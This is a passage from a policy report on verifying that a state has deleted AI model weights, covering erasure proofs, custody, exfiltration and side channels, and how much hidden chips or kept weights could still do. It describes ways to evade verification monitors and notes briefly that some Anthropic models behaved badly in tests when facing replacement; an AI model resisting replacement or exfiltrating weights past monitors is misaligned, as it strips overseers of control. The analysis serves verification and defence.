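A wipe always misses some memory. Amodo Design thinks a minimal operating system should bring the unwiped part below one gibibyte, though its engineers still have to make room for the drivers that run the AI chips. One gibibyte is far too little to hold a leading model, but about 930 trays with one gibibyte each could together hold a one-terabyte model. At four chips per tray, that is fewer than 4,000 chips. Cutting the power to all the trays at once would clear most of this unwiped memory, because working memory loses its contents without electricity, but anything in permanent storage would survive. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo lists them as an unsolved problem.

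A machine can also cheat by getting data from its neighbours. Light can travel through 100 kilometres of optical fibre and back in one millisecond, so a verifier that allowed a full millisecond for an answer would allow help from another city. The verifier can set a tighter limit, since data-centre networks respond within microseconds. But Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* points out that a server can fetch data from the next server in one or two microseconds, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond from its own memory. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that a verifier can tell the two apart over a network. It is therefore safest to disconnect the cluster from everything else and wipe all of it at once. A giver that is shutting its model down anyway loses little by doing this.

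Inspectors must also check the assumptions about hardware by hand. Perito and Tsudik note that no software test can succeed against a device whose hardware has been altered. The verifier's test would not cover a drive the giver has hidden inside a server, so inspectors would have to open a random sample of servers and compare them with the declared design. Bursuc and colleagues add that their protocol is not meant to defeat forensic recovery of overwritten data. This hardly matters against a virus, but a state has forensic laboratories, so shredding the drives is again the better answer.

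Engineers can work on all of these problems, and most already have at least a partial remedy. With a few years' effort and full access to the site, a verifier could probably become very confident that a particular data centre no longer held the weights.

### Copies elsewhere

A proof of erasure shows only that a specific device was erased at a specific time. Someone could have copied the weights to another drive beforehand and could copy them back after the inspectors leave.

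The verifier would have to rely on people to reveal a hidden copy, because a stored file gives off no heat and nobody knows how many copies there were. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible and ready within a year. But one official with a safe could hide a copy, so fewer people might talk than at a secret data centre, which needs a whole staff.

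This is hard on an honest giver too. Its rival can't tell whether it deleted everything or kept one drive, so it gets only part of the credit for giving up its model. The giver itself may not even know whether a copy remains, because an employee may have taken one or a foreign intelligence service may have stolen one.

### Custody from the day of training

The only practical way to prove that no copy of the weights survives is for the verifier to monitor them from the moment they exist. If the weights have only ever been on machines in sealed sites, and too little data has left those sites to contain a copy, then wiping those machines destroys the last copy. Scher and Thiergart rate as medium the feasibility of keeping weights inside the data centre that trained them, or a few others, and think this would take one to five years to develop. The security would have to hold against insiders,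 including the government of the country where the data centre is.

How long the weights take to leak out depends on how fast data can leave the site. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, which gives these times:

| Rate at which data leaves | Time for one terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 3 months |
| 5 kilobits a second | 51 years |
| 1 kilobit a second | 250 years |

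A busy site might well need to send ten megabytes a second, enough for more than a million words of text, to answer its customers. At that rate, the whole model could be sent out in little more than a day, disguised as ordinary answers, so limiting the amount of outgoing data is not enough, and the verifier also has to know what the data is.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from Oxford, proposes a way to check this without reading everyone's conversations. A tap on each cable into or out of the data centre computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of all the data that passes. The verifier gets the fingerprints, and the giver keeps the data. The verifier can later pick some fingerprints and require the giver to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether it complies with the rules. If the giver has altered or lost the data, the fingerprints won't match.

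A checking facility can, for instance, run the model again on the same question to see whether the answer matches. This leaves much less room to smuggle weights out in the answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) concludes that such checks can limit this channel but cannot remove it, because a server that answers customers has to send something. Legitimate answers can also help a rival developer, or the giver's own secret team, to train an imitation by distillation. A site that holds weights awaiting deletion would be safer if it stopped serving the public.

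Data can also leave without using the cables, for example by radio or as faint signals in the power supply. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) examines how a verifier could limit such leaks to a few kilobits a second, using metal enclosures, filters, jamming, sensors and surprise inspections. The equipment would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster it protects. At five kilobits a second, even a fairly small model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years to leak. But the cost and the leakage rate are one researcher's estimates after a three-week survey, and a state would want to see the defences built and attacked before relying on them.

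An agreement should apply the limit to the whole site. MIRI's example design encloses groups of eight racks. If 100 such groups each leaked a different part of the model at five kilobits a second, a receiver outside could assemble one terabyte in about six months. MIRI would ideally also have a perimeter around the building, and the total should be measured there.

Carrying a drive out of the building is still the fastest way to remove the data. Someone who takes ten minutes to walk a one-terabyte drive to the car park moves data at 13 gigabits a second. Guards, searches and cameras therefore deserve at least as much attention as jamming equipment. Cankaya would have the verifier continuously monitor who enters a data centre and which machines they touch.

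Custody also requires a list of what to guard. Cankaya suggests, as one possible rule for an agreement, that developers register a fingerprint of every checkpoint with an independent body during and after training, which the body can hold without learning anything about the weights. At deletion, the giver must account for every file on the list, though the list cannot show how many times each one was copied.

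All this would require a developer that runs its model on several cloud companies' hardware to bring it back to a few guarded buildings, and its researchers could no longer move a checkpoint to another cluster for an experiment. A government might accept these limits for a military project, but a company with hundreds of millions of customers would probably resist unless the state imposed them on its competitors too.

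### Tying the weights to particular chips

The verifier wouldn't need to find a stolen copy of the weights if that copy were useless. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on adding secure processors to AI chips, describes encrypting weights so that only particular chips can use them. If the keys existed only inside those chips, destroying the chips would make every encrypted copy useless, however many the giver had made. The verifier would then only have to count chips, which it knows how to do.

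But keys are much smaller than weights. A typical encryption key has 256 bits. At one kilobit a second, a terabyte would take 250 years to get out, while a key would take a quarter of a second. So the chips would have to generate the keys themselves and never reveal them, and the weights would have to be encrypted from the start of training. The chips also have to decrypt the weights to use them, which gives an owner with a good laboratory something to attack. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the chips would be secure enough.

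Nvidia already offers something similar for commercial use. As Nvidia describes it, a machine receives secrets such as a model's decryption key only after a remote service checks a signed report on the state of the chip and the surrounding system. This helps a developer that doesn't trust the company whose computers it rents, but it does little for a verifier that distrusts the developer, because the developer has had the unencrypted weights all along. A rival government would also have to trust Nvidia, and Cankaya thinks states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers in this way.

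Scher and Thiergart also mention a speculative option in which a monitored central site carries out one small part of the model's computation, perhaps a single layer, and computers elsewhere do the rest. Nobody could run the model without the central site, so deleting that layer would disable every copy at once, and the verifier would only have to confirm that the layer was gone. This works only if the layer is very hard to reproduce, which seems doubtful for one layer out of a hundred, since a giver with all the others could train a replacement.

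A manufacturer could also build the weights into a chip's circuits, so that the chip can run only that model. Each copy of the model would then be an object that inspectors could count and destroy, and its owner could not fine-tune the fixed weights. But the chip's designer and the factory would both need the weights to make it, so the verifier would have to guard the design files as closely as it would otherwise guard the model.

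### When custody starts late

No leading model today has ever been kept under the kind of custody described here, so no verifier could now certify that deleting such a model had removed its last copy.

A giver could offer older evidence, such as network logs, records of who had access to the weights, and interviews with those people. Some developers already restrict access to their weights to prevent theft, and an outsider might find their records fairly convincing. But the giver wrote the logs and could have changed them. They would be stronger evidence if the developer had lodged fingerprints of them with an outside body when they were made. Even accurate logs may not help much, because a one-terabyte copy of the weights would be a small part of what a large data centre sends out in a day.

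The better approach is to start with the next model. If the verifier is present before training begins, it can follow that model's weights from the first checkpoint to the last wipe. The giver would also promise to delete its existing models, but the rival would assume that the giver still had a copy of each. For models trained under custody, the rival could eventually have evidence that they were deleted.

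Like hidden chips, hidden copies of old weights matter less over time if other developers keep improving their models. But if the agreement stops progress everywhere, a hidden copy remains nearly as capable as the best models, and unlike a chip, it doesn't wear out.

A state that might want to make such an offer one day can invite outside custody of its next model now, while relations are tolerable, and decide later whether to delete anything. If it waits until a crisis, it will have no custody record to show a verifier.

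### Deletion orders and promises to preserve

Regulators have ordered companies to delete models, but with much lower standards of proof. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered the political data firm Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data it had collected through a Facebook app and any algorithms derived from that data, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*.

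The best-known case is Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users without asking, and had kept photos it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' pictures.

The settlement's text, the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, has useful wording for a deletion clause. It covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with the users' biometric data, which includes variants and descendants that a narrower phrase would miss. Everalbum had 90 days to delete them and had to confirm the deletion to the FTC in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also ask for further reports, interview staff who agreed to talk, and have its investigators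 pose as customers, but the order required no technical proof of erasure.

A sworn statement that the weights were deleted is some evidence within one country, because the person who signs it can go to prison for lying, and a former employee can report the lie to an authority that the company doesn't control. It is very weak evidence between rival states, because the government that would have to prosecute the liar may have ordered the lie.

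Two other details of these cases apply better to model weights. In 2023 the FTC proposed an order requiring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete the images from its face recognition system and any algorithms built on them, and to direct third parties to do the same. An AI developer's cloud partners and customers would need similar instructions. The Everalbum order also let the company keep material that a court or another law required it to preserve, as long as it declared what it was keeping and why. AI companies are often in litigation, so an offer to delete weights could fail unless the giver's own law released them from such duties to preserve material.

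Some developers have promised not to delete weights. In November 2025 Anthropic announced, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, that it would keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. One reason was that, in tests, some of its models had behaved badly when they faced replacement by a newer version, and the company hoped that a promise of preservation would make this less likely. Anthropic also said that some users value particular models, that researchers can still learn from old ones, and that models might have interests of their own, though it was very unsure about this last point. AI 2040's Plan A also preserves weights rather than deleting them, as part of its measures for the welfare of AI systems.

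A drafter can't ignore such promises. Anthropic's later constitution for its Claude models makes an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement, which might cover a treaty that the United States had put into law. One compromise is to leave a single encrypted copy in a guarded vault and divide the key between the giver, the verifier and a third country, so that nobody could open it alone. Two laboratories still hold declared stocks of smallpox virus on a somewhat similar basis. The rival might object less than expected, because it already has to assume that the giver kept a secret copy, and a declared copy under joint guard adds little to that danger.

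## What kept weights can do on the chips that remain

A giver that has scrapped its declared chips but kept a secret copy of its weights can still use the model. On a cluster small enough to be exempt from monitoring, it could run about ten AI agents at once. That number is plenty for an attack that only has to succeed once, such as breaking into a power company, but far too small to transform an economy. Secret copies therefore matter a great deal to a rival that fears a single successful attack, and much less to one that fears what millions of agents could do together.

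### Memory and speed

To run a model at a useful speed, chips have to hold all of it in memory:

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight + working cache

A model with a trillion weights, or parameters, takes up 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight. The working cache stores intermediate results for the text the model has already processed, so the model doesn't have to process it all again at each step. The cache grows with the length of the text, and every agent needs its own.

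Models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. The arithmetic for each token is roughly:

operations per token = 2 × active weights

Only some weights are active because most of the largest models are divided into many "experts", and each token passes through a few of them. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights but uses 32 billion per token. Each token therefore takes 64 billion operations, and an H100 running at half its theoretical speed could process about 7,800 tokens a second.

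Chips write text much more slowly than they read it. To write each token, they have to fetch the model's active weights from memory, which for Kimi K2.6 means moving 16 gigabytes. A machine that moves 100 gigabytes a second can't write more than about six tokens a second for one user, however fast its processor is. Reading is faster because the chips can process many tokens of a document together.

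Serving several users at once makes better use of each fetch but makes each user wait longer. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* gives measurements from May 2026 for a server with eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

| Simultaneous users | Tokens written per second for each user | Total written per second |
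|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91 | 365 |
| 16 | 47 | 746 |
| 32 | 29 | 924 |
| 64 | 17 | 1,067 |

The server processed about 9,400 tokens a second at its busiest, including input tokens. In theory, eight chips at half speed could have processed about 62,000. An estimate of a hidden cluster's output based only on its operations per second will therefore be several times too high.

### A desktop machine

An ordinary desktop computer has far less than 500 gigabytes of working memory, so it would have to keep most of the model on a drive and fetch weights as needed. If the drive reads 8 gigabytes a second, each token takes two seconds, and an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about five and a half hours. A user willing to wait that long could ask the model a few questions.

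An expensive workstation with more than 500 gigabytes of memory does much better. If it moves 800 gigabytes a second, it can generate at most 50 tokens a second, and perhaps half that in practice. That is fast enough to run one agent, which provides at most 24 agent-hours a day.

Long documents would slow it down, though. A workstation that performs 25 trillion useful operations a second would need over four minutes to read 100,000 tokens, while sixteen H100s would need about a second. An agent that works through a large body of code has to do this kind of reading constantly.

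### Sixteen H100s

MIRI's draft treaty exempts clusters of up to sixteen H100s from monitoring. At 80 gigabytes each, sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than the 1,128 in the H200 server that SemiAnalysis tested. The instructions for running *Kimi K2.6* on SGLang, a free program for serving models, recommend the same kind of server. The H200 measurements are therefore a reasonable guide to what sixteen H100s can do, although sixteen H100s normally occupy two servers, and data moves more slowly between servers than within one.

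On those figures, the exempt cluster could serve about 30 users at 29 tokens a second. Agents need more memory than people asking short questions, because an agent may carry 100,000 tokens of code, notes and earlier attempts from step to step. SGLang puts the cache of Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model, at about 1.1 kilobytes per token in each layer that uses its main compression method. If Kimi K2.6 needs the same in all of its 61 layers, 100,000 tokens take up 7 gigabytes. In a simple setup, every chip keeps its own copy of this cache. Each H100 has about 49 gigabytes left after loading its share of the weights, so the cluster has room for seven such agents. Software that splits the cache between chips can fit more.

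Two sets of measurements give similar numbers. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a benchmark that replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) reports a result of 1.4 agents per H200 chip, or about eleven for a server of eight. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 116 tokens a second per chip, counting both input and output, when each user gets 30 output tokens a second. At that rate, sixteen chips would serve about seven users with the same mix of input and output. DeepSeek R1 is somewhat smaller than Kimi K2.6, but the test stored its weights at a full byte each.

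A reasonable round estimate is ten agents, which gives 240 agent-hours a day. The chips would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens, so satellites would not help find them.

The model might also be too big. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at half a byte each take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of sixteen H100s. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of another serving program, describes running it on sixteen of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, at 118 tokens a second for a single user and 370 with a technique that drafts several tokens ahead. SGLang's *Kimi K3* guide also has a layout for eight GB300s. If one GB300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, eight count as 20, just over the exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their best models. It might be useful for a giver to disclose them, since the verifier could then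 work out how small a cluster would run the models. The giver could still compress its model further or train a smaller one to imitate it, though the result would be somewhat less capable.

### 20,000 undeclared chips

The simplest way to use 20,000 hidden H100s is to split them into 1,250 groups of sixteen. If each group ran ten agents, the chips would run 12,500 agents, or 300,000 agent-hours a day.

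Large installations can get more output from each server. In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published an account of its own serving system, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces that account. Over one day, an average of about 227 servers, each with eight H800s (a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market), processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. That is about 8,600 output tokens a second per server, eight times as many as SemiAnalysis measured on its single H200 server. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second.

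Much of the difference comes from how DeepSeek spread the model across chips. When 64 users share one server, their tokens pass through different experts, so the chips fetch most of the model at every step to produce just 64 tokens. If the experts are spread over hundreds of chips, each chip holds only a few and can use each fetch for tokens from many more users. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes the same approach on 128 H200s and notes that it also frees memory for larger caches. The drawbacks are heavy traffic between servers and idle chips when few tokens need their experts. An exempt cluster of sixteen chips can't get much of the benefit of spreading experts out.

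DeepSeek's workload was also easier than the SemiAnalysis test. Its users supplied fewer than four tokens for each one they received, rather than eight, and the system had already stored results for more than half of its users' input. Leaving out the stored input, each DeepSeek server processed only about 2.4 times as many tokens as the H200 server. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens a second per server on 96 H100s, with inputs of only about 2,000 tokens. All these figures are far better than a giver could expect with long-running agents.

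At DeepSeek's rate, 20,000 chips could serve about a million short conversations at once. The same chips would probably run between 12,500 agents and a few times that number. To reach the higher figure, the giver would have to gather its chips on fast networks, which would make them easier to find. The 20,000 chips would draw 14 megawatts, not counting cooling.

The type of chip matters even more. Vaughan gives 57.5 agents for each GB300, about 40 times as many as for an H200. This fits with NVIDIA's claim of up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt, since the newer chip uses roughly twice the power. If the 20,000 hidden H100-equivalents were 8,000 GB300s in complete racks, they could run 460,000 agents. An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic, but running agents depends at least as much on memory and the links between chips. A verifier worried about kept weights should therefore ask for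 the chip types as well as the total.

| Hardware | Simultaneous agents | Agent-hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation with over 500 GB of memory | At most 1 | At most 24 |
| 16 H100s | About 10 | About 240 |
| 20,000 H100s in groups of 16 | About 12,500 | About 300,000 |
| 8,000 GB300s in full racks | About 460,000 | About 11 million |

### Tasks that need only a few copies

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) recently measured how much computing it takes to do one dangerous task, breaking into a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest such network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs,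 with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run cost about $50.

The network followed many recommended security practices, and its builders had not planted a way in. But the conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security team watched the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. An attack on a real company with alert defenders would probably take longer and fail more often. A government running its own model would have no safeguards to get around, so testing without them is realistic here.

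If GPT-6.2 Astra fitted on sixteen H100s and ran like Kimi K2.6, 240 agent-hours would cover about fifteen such runs a day. The cost of a run, $168, gives a rough check. At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price that DeepSeek assumed, it buys 84 chip-hours, so the exempt cluster could complete four or five runs a day. This is probably too low, because the price of using a commercial model covers much more than chips. vLLM (2026) found that serving three open-weight models on one's own hardware cost between 14.6 and 106 times less than Anthropic charges for Opus 5. The comparison is loose because those models differ from Opus 5, but at the lower ratio the cluster could complete more than 60 runs a day.

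Whichever figure is closest, a cluster that costs about $500,000 could keep up a steady series of attacks. With 20,000 hidden H100s, the giver could make thousands of attempts a day, though it would probably have too few targets worth attacking to use all the chips.

A workstation would be slow. In tests on an earlier, easier network, AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The workstation described above would need three days just to process that many tokens once, and longer to generate the ones the model writes. It might finish a single attempt in a week or two. A state could buy a hundred such machines without anyone noticing, but using sixteen H100s would be simpler.

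More time can also make up for fewer chips. *More compute, more capability*, a 2026 study listed on AISI's blog, found that raising the compute limit changes how hard a task an agent can solve. Sixteen H100s provide about 11,500 chip-hours in a month, more than 130 times the 84 chip-hours that $168 buys at $2 an hour. A giver with one important target could use all of those hours on it.

### Tasks that need mass deployment

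Running an economy on AI would take far more hardware. The 12,500 agents on 20,000 hidden H100s would work the equivalent of 37,500 eight-hour shifts a day. In a country with 150 million workers, that is one extra worker for every 4,000. Agents may work faster than people, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated 10 to 100 times faster. Even at 100 times, the hidden chips would add only about 2.5% to the workforce. Before the deal, a giver with 20 million H100-equivalents could have run about 12.5 million agents at the same number of agents per chip, so it has lost 99.9% of this capacity even if it kept the weights.

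Automating AI research is a harder case because it needs far fewer workers than running an economy, and 12,500 agents running around the clock would outnumber the research staff of any AI company. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a chip running an agent can't also run an experiment. If the giver used half its hidden chips for agents, it would have 10,000 left for experiments, while an unrestricted rival might have millions.

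That would probably slow the hidden project. It might still find better algorithms, which need less hardware to use than to discover, and the agents could try ideas on small models first. A verifier can be fairly relaxed about a hidden cluster of 16 chips used for AI research, but should worry about one with 20,000.

### Improving the kept model on a few chips

Fine-tuning usually needs more memory than running a model. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its latest correction and a record of earlier corrections. A model with a trillion weights would need about 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s.

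Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. The original weights stay fixed, and training changes only a small set of added numbers that adjust their effect. The chips then have to hold the original model, the additions and some working data. LMSYS (2026) improved Kimi K3 using LoRA with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. In a 12-hour run, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 43.3% to 76.7%, or from 13 to 23 correct answers out of 30. The problems had been public for two years, so the result mainly shows that the method works on a model of this size.

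The exempt cluster could do a lot of this training within the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* requires no approval for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. At the speed assumed in that paper, sixteen H100s reach that total in about a week. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, so a week could train Kimi K2.6 on about 50 billion tokens, or several hundred thousand books. In practice the giver would process fewer tokens, but few specialised subjects have that much written about them.

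A giver could use fine-tuning to teach its old model about new software, a particular weapon system or a rival's networks. It could also restore knowledge that the developers had left out for safety. AISI found that removing dangerous material from the training data of biological models is an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning may undo it.

Improving general ability on so few chips is much harder. Reinforcement learning requires the chips to generate a great many attempts. At about 1,070 tokens a second, a small cluster can produce about 9,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each in a day, which is enough for short mathematics problems. But if each attempt is a 15-hour task like AISI's test, the cluster completes about fifteen a day, which is too few to learn much from.

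Developers of leading models use far more computing. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), xAI reportedly used roughly 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, about as much as on pre-training, though this doesn't seem to have improved the model much. At the speed the treaty's drafters assume, sixteen H100s would need about two centuries to do that much computing. The 20,000 hidden chips could do it in about two months, or four in the slower, more precise arithmetic common in training. The chips could also run the kept model to generate training data for its successor. OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on the output of an earlier model, o1.

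### How quickly a frozen model loses value

A kept model that the giver cannot improve much falls behind if others keep improving theirs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into a simulated network that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, broke into every time. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, compares the two models on a set of hacking challenges. The success rate rose from 17% to 39% on the hard challenges and from 14% to 63% on the easy ones, although neither model solved any in the most difficult class. A state that had secretly kept GPT-5.6 Sol would have a noticeably weaker tool than anyone with GPT-6 Astra.

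AISI also tracks the length of hacking task that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026 this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded the trend. At that pace, the best models would handle tasks about six times as long after one year, while the frozen model's limit would stay the same.

Open-weight models are a useful benchmark for the value of a secret copy, because the giver could download one even if it had deleted its own model. In hacking tests in 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. As long as open-weight developers keep up this pace, a secret copy of a leading model gives its owner an advantage for about half a year and very little after that. AISI cautions that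 its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If an agreement also stopped the release of open weights, the advantage could last indefinitely.

However, the old model may come to run faster on the same chips without any change to its weights. vLLM used a drafting technique to triple the speed of Kimi K3 without new hardware. Better tools and instructions can also improve the model's results.

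Ageing also matters more for some tasks than for others. An old model becomes less useful for hacking because defenders with newer models can find and repair the weaknesses it can exploit. But human immune systems don't improve when AI does, so if a model can already give decisive help with a biological weapon, it will still be able to in five years, unless governments have used the time to build up vaccines, detection and other defences.

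### Is it worth guarding weights in themselves?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that expensive inference makes stolen weights less useful. He considers a future in which training stays at about the level of GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, while the computing power used per task grows a hundredfold. A thief of the weights would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay to run the model, which would be most of the total cost. The same chips would also run only a hundredth as many copies.

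Ord became more cautious about this during 2025. The abstract of the February version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) concludes that the change would lower the importance of securing weights. The October version weakens this to "somewhat lower" and makes an exception for anyone who needs only a few high-stakes tasks done, such as finding information about chemical or biological weapons. More models become good enough for them because they can buy better results with more computing.

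The argument applies to a giver with secret copies as well as to a thief, and it is convincing for mass deployment. If each task took a hundred times as much computing, the 20,000 hidden H100s would run 125 agents instead of 12,500, and a workstation would be useless for long tasks.

It works less well for sixteen H100s. A hundred times $168 is $16,800, which buys 8,400 chip-hours at $2 per chip-hour. The exempt cluster could supply that in 22 days. A criminal might give up, but a government that wanted to get into one particular network could easily wait three weeks. Ord himself makes this exception, and it matters most to a verifier because inspectors are least likely to find small clusters.

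Costs have both risen and fallen. Breaking into AISI's network cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers can reach new abilities sooner by using more computing per task, and later models often reach the same level for less money. A giver that kept the cheaper model could run it with little trouble.

*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* makes an argument similar to Ord's but separates terrorists from states. A terrorist group that stole an expensive model might be unable to pay for much output. If two states both had the model, the one with more chips and electricity could outcompete the other. The giver in a relinquishment deal is a state or a large company, so it can afford to run a few copies. It would lose a contest that depends on scale against a rival that had kept its chips, which should reassure the rival about everything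 except tasks that need only a few copies.

Others have treated weights as worth guarding regardless of what they cost to run. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sets out five levels of protection, the highest meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The reasoning is that a weight file contains the result of all the money, data and skill that went into training, and a thief can get it for only the cost of a break-in.

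The US export rule of January 2025, since rescinded, took a similar approach, controlling closed weights as well as chips. Eighteen close partners were exempt from most of the limits, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced an effective ban. Companies running data centres abroad would have had to track and report where the chips and closed weights went.

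A ban on sending weights to China makes sense only if the weights would be useful there, and China already had plenty of chips. The sixteen-chip case supports restricting weights. H100s are ordinary commercial goods, and $500,000 buys enough of them to run ten agents, so the weights are the only part a government could hope to keep out of reach. For mass deployment, the chip controls mattered more, because copied weights are of little use for running an economy without enough chips.

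Open-weight models limit how much such protection can achieve. Within ten days of the rule's publication, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models. The rule covered only closed weights, so it would not have stopped anyone from downloading R1. Guarding a closed model protects only the capabilities it has beyond the best open model, and a deal that requires the giver to delete its weights removes only those capabilities.

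A giver that secretly keeps a copy of the weights also risks losing it to a third party. The giver has to hide the copy from inspectors, so it can't use the ordinary protections of a large security staff and outside checks. The copy may end up on a few drives in a safe, known to a handful of officials. If one of them sells it, the buyer needs only sixteen H100s to use it, and both governments may be unaware of the sale.

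## What kept chips can do once the weights are deleted

If every copy of the weights is deleted but the giver keeps its data centres, data and staff, it can train the model again. With 100,000 H100s, the computing would take between one and ten months, depending on the size of the run. In the meantime, it can use the same chips to run an open-weight model that is only a few months behind the best public ones.

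### How long a new training run takes

The basic sum is:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. The figures below assume 10^15 operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation, slightly below the 50% that training runs commonly reach.

xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which in mid-2026 listed it as the largest known run. At 4×10^14 useful operations a second per chip, that comes to 1.25×10^12 chip-seconds, or about 14.5 million chip-days. A million chips would finish the run in 14 days and 100,000 in 145 days. With 20,000 chips the giver would need two years, and with the 16 that MIRI's draft exempts, about 2,500 years.

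The newest figures for leading models fall both above and below this one. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026) relays a New York Times estimate of nearly 10^27 operations for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

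| Chips | 10^26 FLOP | 5×10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 14 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 145 days | 10 months |
| 20,000 | 145 days | 2 years | 4 years |
| 16 | 500 years | 2,500 years | 5,000 years |

The lowest figure may not apply to Anthropic's strongest models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that McCandlish said "most" models, so the largest may have used more. Nesov's working guess for one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, is 3×10^26.

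Companies usually keep the total compute used in a training run secret for competitive reasons. A verifier should insist on seeing this figure, because if the run used a tenth of the compute the verifier assumed, the kept chips could retrain the deleted model in a tenth of the expected time.

Few developers could use a million chips for one run today, so the shortest times in the table are optimistic. But the giver in the earlier example has 20 million H100-equivalents, and would have 100,000 if it kept only 0.5% of them.

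### What the formula leaves out

The formula works best for pre-training, where the work is uniform, and less well for the reinforcement learning that follows, which makes a large difference to a model's ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 did almost equally well on the usual measure of pre-training but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

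Reinforcement learning takes longer than its FLOP total suggests because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them, and writing uses chips inefficiently. The H200 server in the previous section reached only about 8% of its theoretical speed when serving text. If writing a token takes two operations per active weight at that 8%, and learning from it takes six at 40%, this stage takes about twice as long as the formula predicts. The slowdown would be smaller on larger installations.

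Extra chips don't speed up training much when the practice tasks are long. If a model needs 15 hours for each attempt, and developers update it 100 times with a fresh batch of attempts each time, training takes at least two months on any number of chips, unless they overlap the batches to save some of that time.

The giver also has to prepare data, restart failed runs, and test the new model. Testing for dangerous behaviour can take weeks. Deleting weights could make things worse, because a giver rushing to regain its lead would be tempted to skip these tests.

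However, developers choose to make normal training runs longer than they have to be. Epoch AI estimates that longer training times account for about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018. A giver that had lost its only model could train a replacement faster by using more chips.

### Know-how, saved data and checkpoints

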